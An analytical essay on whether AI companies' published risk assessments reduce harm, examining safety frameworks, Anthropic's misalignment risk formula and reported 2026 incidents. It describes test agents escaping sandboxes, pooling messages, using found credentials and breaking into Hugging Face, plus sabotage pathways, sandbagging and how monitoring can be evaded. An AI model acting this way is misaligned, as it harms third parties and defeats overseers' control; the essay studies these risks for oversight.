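# Do Published AI Company Risk Assessments Reduce Harm, and What Would They Need to Disclose?

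## What companies publish, and what it would mean for it to reduce harm

Companies that build advanced AI models assess how dangerous those models are, and some publish their conclusions. A risk assessment here means a company's reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from its AI systems are with its safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The harms range from everyday abuse such as fraud to catastrophes that have not yet happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the practice to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), when companies began to publish policies on severe risks. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more have since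 joined them.

Supporters expect published risk assessments to make AI less dangerous. Testing this takes some care, because the term "risk assessment" covers several kinds of document, and publishing them could prevent harm in several ways.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of ability, known as a capability threshold. It shows readers what the company has promised before any particular model exists. The newest is from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy on its website on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company will watch for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and will sort its unreleased models into three tiers by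 comparing them with other models. DeepSeek may release a model weaker than the best open-weight models (those whose underlying files anyone can download and run) after an ordinary safety assessment. Anything stronger needs the approval of a new ethics committee before DeepSeek releases the files. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), a longer account in Chinese, adds that DeepSeek will test the stronger models without the safeguards of its own online service, since the download doesn't include them. Because the policy compares DeepSeek's models with the best open-weight ones, whenever a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release a more capable one without asking its committee.

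When a company releases a new model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report. Readers want to know what the model can do and why the company thought it fit to release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single model in two forms with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It admitted some uncertainty about this, and released Fable, the form open to everyone, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

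In a risk report, a company assesses the danger from all its models together, including any that only its own staff use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Its August 2026 report covered an unreleased model more capable than the one then on sale.

A transparency report is a company's regular publication of counts showing how much abuse it has caught and acted on. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Over the same months, users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans and sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. These counts are hard to interpret because a rise in bans could mean either more abuse or better detection. Outsiders can't tell which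 without the total number of accounts and an estimate of the abuse that went undetected.

### Who publishes

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for the models they release. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions under which they would hold back a release, and only seven commit to elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do during testing. If a company doesn't try hard enough, a dangerous model can score low. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

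No Chinese company was on METR's list, and Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from Reuters. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch, when it could still have informed anyone's decision to use the model, for only nine releases (1.1% of the total). It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

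The count averages about 95 releases per company, so it probably includes many minor versions, and it goes back to years when hardly anyone published such results. It covers only Chinese firms, so it doesn't show how they compare with American ones. It also doesn't measure how much testing the companies did, since they may have tested in private.

### Doing an assessment, publishing it and having it checked

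At least one of them, DeepSeek, apparently did test in private. In September 2025 Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, repeated a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of severe risks. Nobody outside the company knows the evaluation's scope or timing. Outside evaluators can also withhold the names of the models they test. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

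So a company can assess without publishing, and an outsider can check without the public learning much. Each act has its own effect, and each effect is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

- Doing an assessment has an effect if the company behaves differently from how it would have behaved had it never looked for hazards.
- Publishing has an effect if the company, holding the same findings, acts differently because outsiders can read them, or if the outsiders themselves do.
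- Checking has an effect if a reviewer's access or independence changes the findings, or changes how seriously the company and its readers take them.

People often treat testing, publishing and outside review as one thing, partly because companies that do one tend to do the others. Anthropic tests its models, publishes a risk report, and gave METR (2026) non-public material for a review of one section of the February 2026 edition. If its models then caused less harm than a rival's, we couldn't tell which of the three was responsible, or whether Anthropic was simply a more careful company to begin with. If nearly all the benefit comes from testing, a duty to publish helps mainly by forcing reluctant companies to test, but if it comes from outside review, reports that haven't been reviewed may be worth very little.

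Companies can assess a risk competently and still tell the public something different, as the histories of tobacco and oil show. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes both cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company kept describing climate projections as speculative. These assessments did the public little good because the people who held them had reasons to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

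Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were already public in the 1950s, and the tobacco industry still managed to cast doubt on them, so Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to verify what companies disclose. They treat transparency as a means to accountability that is often insufficient by itself, and concede that its effects are "diffuse and indirect" and therefore hard to measure.

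Publication can also do harm. Readers may take pre-release test results as an assurance of safety, a risk that Bommasani and colleagues flag, and precise details of a weakness can help an attacker. Companies also have a reason to sound reassuring when they write for investors, and Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said in the Digitimes article that American companies publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising.

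### Routes from a document to less harm

An assessment prevents nothing unless somebody acts differently because of it. There are five main ways in which that could happen.

- The company finds a hazard it did not know about. This needs no publication at all, only tests that look in the right place and push the model hard enough.
- The company changes a decision. It might delay a release, cancel it or add safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company credits strong safeguards with allowing it to offer the successor to all users.
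- Outsiders react. Customers, investors, journalists, lawmakers and the company's own staff can read the document and apply pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worked through the latest system card under headings that include "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Criticism like that reduces harm only if it reaches someone who can make the company change course.
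- A reviewer corrects the assessment. Someone with access to non-public evidence may spot a weak argument or a missing test, ideally before the company has acted on the conclusion.
- A court or regulator enforces it. Once a company has put a promise or a factual claim in writing, the law may be able to hold the company to it.

Enforcement can come very late. The four largest American tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998, some four decades after the evidence on lung cancer had become strong and too late to help the smokers who had already died. The settlement, estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years, may still have deterred other companies.

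The routes also depend on one another. A company that catches six hazards in ten and acts on half of those prevents at most three in ten, however well it writes up the results. Reviewers can raise the share it catches or the share it acts on. The prospect of a lawsuit could have the opposite effect if managers decide it is safer not to have a damaging finding on file.

### Why counting catastrophes cannot settle the question

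There are too few cases for the most direct test, which would compare the number of catastrophes at companies that carry out and publish assessments with the number at companies that do not.

Suppose that a company without assessments has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that assessments cut this to 0.5%. That would be a very large benefit. The unit of observation is the company-year, meaning one company watched for one year. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at the 5% significance level, which allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not. The standard formula for the number of company-years in each group is

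n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly probabilities, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. Putting in 0.01 and 0.005 gives 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 company-years in each group.

With twelve companies in each group, the study would take about 390 years and require roughly 47 catastrophes in one group and 23 in the other. If the true probabilities are ten times smaller, it would need about 47,000 company-years per group.

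Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that which companies carry out assessments is random, that the yearly risk stays constant, and that disasters at different companies are independent. In reality, careful companies may be more likely to publish, and models change within months.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also almost no evidence that assessments work. Twelve companies over three years make 36 company-years. If each company had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of none in that time would still be about 70%. At 0.5%, it would be about 83%.

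The required sample size depends on the number of harmful events, and detecting a halving takes about 70 across both groups. Frequent harms are therefore much easier to study. If one conversation in 100,000 led to some lesser harm, and a safeguard halved that rate, about 4.7 million conversations in each group would be enough to show it, and a popular chatbot could supply them quickly. Car crashes are also common, which is why the American road safety agency can estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year.

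For catastrophes, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues defend reasoning from indirect evidence in general, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible harm. Some of the evidence comes from intermediate outcomes along the five routes, such as hazards that companies found before release, decisions they changed, mistakes that reviewers caught and promises that regulators enforced. More comes from frequent harms and from older industries such as mining and oil, which have long records of accidents and disclosure rules.

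All of the evidence that published assessments reduce harm is indirect. A company might have made the safer decision without publishing one, and filters that work well against fraud may fail against a skilled biologist. Older industries offer more direct evidence because their harms can be counted, but it may not apply to AI, because mine inspectors already knew what a roof fall looked like, whereas AI companies are partly guessing at what to look for.

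## How a company reaches its risk verdict

A company has to combine test scores, monitoring records and guesses about the future into a single judgement before it can call the risk from its models "low". Anthropic explains how it does this in its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers its models as of 15 July. The two that matter most are Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model for Anthropic's own staff.

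Anthropic arrived at this form in under a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered one kind of danger from the summer 2025 models. It took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to the lead author's talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* added other dangers and covered every model the company runs.

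These reports cover only catastrophes, which Anthropic describes as harms like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The August edition deals with three threats:

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings.** An AI system uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, against the wishes of the people in charge.
- **Automated research and development.** AI speeds up research, above all research on AI itself, so much that power shifts abruptly or people lose control of the technology.
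- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Someone uses a model to make one. Anthropic judges known weapons and novel ones separately, so there are four verdicts in all.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
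| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic also revised its February verdict on known weapons to "low" after learning that its biological filters had not been running on contractors' platforms for eleven months.

To assess the risk from automated research, Anthropic relies partly on a test in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3% of them and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Its policy also sets an early-warning threshold, which is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)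 found it plausible that they had.

Anthropic argues most formally about misalignment, so its reasoning is easiest to inspect there.

### Eight pathways to harm

Anthropic names eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They fall roughly into pairs:

- The model weakens research meant to make AI safer, either by quietly not trying across many tasks or by undermining particular projects.
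- It helps future misaligned models, by hiding back doors in code or by poisoning the data that will train them.
- It escapes control, by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed inside the company.
- It does damage elsewhere, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

Most of these do no direct harm. They are dangerous because they make a later disaster more likely. In February, Anthropic gave an example of the scale it had in mind, which was a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

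The definition of the threat became narrower between the two editions. In February it included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August definition excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one incident that Anthropic disclosed in August, an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted many other jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If so, the incident would not count as misalignment under the new definition, however much damage it caused.

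Anthropic claims that its list is good enough to base a verdict on. Mowshowitz disagrees, because he thinks the eight pathways are plausible but that ruling them out doesn't rule out everything else. A company that has designed its defences around eight named dangers will look well defended against those eight. Finding out how it would cope with a surprise would require testing it on dangers it hadn't prepared for. This seems to me true of any such list, however long.

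### The formula

Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether anyone knows about it and how widely it shows up. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think a model probably has it. It is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should bring it out, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from the eight pathways is then a sum over three kinds:

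Covered risk = (p₁ × h₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × h₂ × u₂) + (p₃ × h₃ × u₃)

Here 1 stands for known misalignment, 2 for unknown and pervasive misalignment, and 3 for unknown and context-dependent misalignment. For each kind, p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Two more terms complete the total:

Total risk = covered risk + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

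Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI system introduces on purpose. Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but useful only if someone can fill in the terms. Anthropic describes the terms in words and defends those descriptions in a series of numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
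|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low once multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | Part of Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 covers the unlisted pathways and Claim 8 the engineered kind.

Anthropic accepts that its models have behaved in misaligned ways, but argues that the examples so far fall well short of catastrophe and mostly look like a model trying too hard to finish its task.

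Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four lines of evidence, and Anthropic rates how unlikely each one makes it. Earlier models showed no such misalignment ("unlikely"). When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to spot ("somewhat unlikely"). The training that produced the current models probably didn't cause it ("somewhat unlikely"). The company's alignment assessment, which tests how a model behaves and why, would probably have revealed it ("unlikely"). Each line alone supports a weaker conclusion than "very unlikely". Together they can support a stronger one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and a model that was good at hiding its misalignment would undermine at least three of them at once.

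Claim 5 depends on Anthropic's reasoning that a model would have to try many times to do serious harm, that some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would then step in. If monitoring caught a random 2% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in a hundred would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a model that acted only where it wasn't monitored could make all hundred attempts without being caught. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some internal use in ways a sufficiently aware model could predict, and it withheld the specific weaknesses from the public version.

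Catching one attempt in many is also not very reassuring when a single success can't be undone, as when a model copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that it would detect and contain such an escape. Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing and saw no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would have mild consequences.

### The claim that supports the others

Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, although it does not appear in the formula. In it, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving noticeable signs. In tests, the models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, keeping incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote, disguising their actions and choosing safe moments to misbehave.

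Anthropic often argues that it looked for a problem and didn't find one. How reassuring that is depends on how likely it was to find the problem if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous tendency, and that the company's checks would detect the tendency, if present, 90% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has it falls to about 1.1%. If the checks would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7.2%.

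The formula can give a much higher risk if Claim 1 is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unknown pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% probability and that half of the resulting harm gets past the safeguards. The product is 0.05% of the full harm. If Claim 1 is false, the clean test results are weaker evidence, so the probability might be 1%. Safeguards that depend on noticing trouble would also work less well, so perhaps 90% of the harm gets through. The product is then 0.9% of the full harm, 18 times as large.

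With these figures, even modest doubt about Claim 1 accounts for most of the result. If Anthropic were 90% sure of the claim, the term would average 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.9%, or 0.135%, and two-thirds of that would come from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Readers would therefore learn more if Anthropic stated its confidence in Claim 1 as a number than if it refined the estimates that depend on the claim.

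Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Anthropic also says that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

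Some of Anthropic's own disclosures weaken the evidence for Claim 1. The company relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and it tries to avoid grading that reasoning during training because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. But it found that the reasoning had leaked into grading in 2.7% of training episodes for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks. Separately, METR (2025) agreed during the pilot that the risk was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious.

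There is also some direct evidence of how well Anthropic detects incidents. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

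That last search is much better evidence than an absence of reports, because Anthropic looked deliberately and the search found all four cases it already knew about. The earlier misses still weaken the support Claim 1 provides. Claude had little reason to hide what it was doing, because the test instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, yet Anthropic overlooked the behavior for months.

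### From the argument to a word

On 4 August, ten days before Anthropic published its report, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during a test. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

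Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the August report. It still raised its misalignment verdict from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, but added that its arguments probably supported "very low". Raising the verdict was a reasonable response to evidence it hadn't examined, but it means that Anthropic did not derive the published verdict from the formula.

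Anthropic's rating of the overall risk as "very low" is hard to defend under its own formula, which adds up the separate risks. A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part, and Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" in Claim 8. Mowshowitz, who noticed this, would call the overall risk at least "low" and is inclined towards "medium".

The incidents influenced the misalignment verdict partly because cyberattacks don't have their own chapter in the report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading of the report, nevertheless identifies them as the largest source of change in the whole document. Mowshowitz understands the case for leaving them out, since a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does assess cyberattacks under a separate policy,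 its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's Senate Bill 53 and other legal requirements. The four verdicts therefore don't cover all the severe risks the company assesses, and a reader who wants its view of them all has to combine two sets of documents.

Terms such as "low" and "very low" have no fixed meaning in these verdicts. In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), issued in April for Mythos Preview, described the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. Two months later, the verdict was "low". Without a scale, nobody outside the company can tell whether that last change from "very low" to "low" means the risk is 10% higher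 or ten times higher.

Anthropic gives numbers for novel weapons, and they show how wide a range of probabilities a word like "low" can cover. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range that Anthropic discusses, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups.

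The top of that range is 0.2% a year. Anthropic also says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a novel weapon could be at least ten times worse than COVID-19. On those figures, a 0.2% chance of such a weapon carries at least twice the expected damage of a 1% chance of the pandemic, so even a low probability could mean an expected loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. However, the range appears to describe the whole threat, and Anthropic's models may add only a little to it.

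### Weighing the risks against the benefits

After judging each risk, Anthropic asks whether it should continue its work. In February it concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do useful things. Its August list of these includes giving Mythos Preview to defenders of critical software before any general release, supporting some AI safety laws, and publishing information about its models' risks. Against these benefits, Anthropic counts the ways it speeds up AI development elsewhere, for example when rivals train on its models' outputs or its success attracts investment.

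It gives no figure for the risk or the benefits, so a reader can't check the conclusion or work out how much higher the risk would have to be to reverse it. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the benefits but doubts that any company could judge this question objectively.

The verdict also depends on which risk the company assesses. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If five companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, since users could switch to another, yet the five together may still be very dangerous. Anthropic commits to addressing both measures for each threat, which at least stops it from reporting only the smaller one.

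### Verdicts based on thresholds

Other companies mostly use a shorter procedure, in which they test a model, compare the results with a threshold, and apply the safeguards that threshold requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels in each of three areas. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

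| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention |
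| AI self-improvement | Matches the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model it rates High, and also during development for a model it rates Critical. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The original version of this policy, from December 2023, had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) and scored models both before and after safeguards.

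Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) works similarly, using capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches certain levels, the company also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release.

Unlike a verdict such as "low", thresholds let outsiders check later whether the company kept to them. A company can rewrite its thresholds, as Anthropic did with two between February and August, but outsiders can see the change.

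Capability thresholds still leave room for judgement. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Once a model is treated as High, the verdict depends on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic tries to answer the same question by estimating the harm that gets past its safeguards.

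Thresholds are least useful for misalignment, because capability tests are accurate only if the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging, could stay below any threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research area and sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's longer form of argument at least addresses the possibility, though only in Claim 1.

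## Whether the assessments find the hazards that matter

A company's risk assessment covers only the hazards its staff thought to look for, however careful their reasoning. By late 2026, enough information about Anthropic and OpenAI had become public to compare some of their published assessments with what was happening inside the companies at the time.

### The biological filters that were not running

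Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

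A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so dangerous exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix it.

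When Anthropic reached its February 2026 conclusion on known weapons, nine months into the gap, it counted the people who could use Claude without the filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, users with US security clearances on a government version, and a few hundred others. It left out the 50,000 contractors because, as it admitted in August, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

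Much of the February analysis was about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its defences. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that worked across many questions. It had previously estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. It considered a filter outage similar but worse, and expected outages to be rare. The outage on the feedback platforms lasted eleven months. Anthropic had put much more work into testing how hard the filters were to beat than into confirming that they were on.

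Anthropic did check for faults of this kind. It regularly sent identical test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the filters blocked the same content in each place, but it did not test the feedback platforms this way. METR's outside review did not catch the fault either, because it covered only the section on automated research.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people sent during the affected months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the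 gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects a would-be weapon maker to need help over weeks or months.

This is fairly good evidence about the 62 transcripts, but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have shown up. Staff read 30 of the 378, so if exactly one was a real attempt, they had about an 8% chance of reading it. The whole result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

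Although there was no sign of actual harm, Anthropic raised its February verdict to "low" because the original argument had assumed that the filters were working. The company added that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same platforms had already had another problem. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models without authorization. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

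### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the agents responsible ran on a research model it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

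OpenAI had published two relevant assessments in the preceding months. In April, its system card for GPT-5.5 said the company had no evidence of the misaligned tendencies or long-range autonomy that a model would need to escape or to sabotage research inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, reported that Sol could find weaknesses in software but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself in testing. It also warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked. In one internal case, the model had searched for hidden login credentials and used them without permission.

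That warning was relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also used credentials they had found. But OpenAI described the rate of such behaviour as low, and the system card covered only models the company was preparing to release, which excluded the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also meant the agents in most of its tests to work in isolation. These agents had found a way to leave each other messages, and by pooling their discoveries they could do far more than any one of them alone, which testing a single agent would not have revealed.

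OpenAI should also have assessed the danger under another policy, its Frontier Governance Framework. In that document, published in May, the company promised to assign every new model a risk tier for loss of control and three other dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law.

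Some of its staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in. The dates below are from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service, on the same day that OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card |
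| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI fixes the flaws it has found and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

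OpenAI therefore had part of the evidence about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages between agents or understand why they mattered. Better tests would not have fixed this, because the company had already seen the behaviour but had not told the people who needed to know.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it searched. In those six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, which it could reach because a setup mistake had left the internet connection open. The two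 organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Yet Anthropic found them in only about a day once it had a reason to look.

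Anthropic had been checking most of its evaluations afterwards by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Sampling is a poor way to catch something this rare. If the company had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been 47%.

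The fourth incident, from January, reflects worse on the February risk report because it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model the report assessed. Anthropic already had a transcript of this early version breaking into outside systems when it issued its verdict on sabotage, but staff did not notice it until August, when they were gathering material for METR's investigation. Knowing about the incident might not have changed the verdict, since Anthropic does not consider it more severe than the other three.

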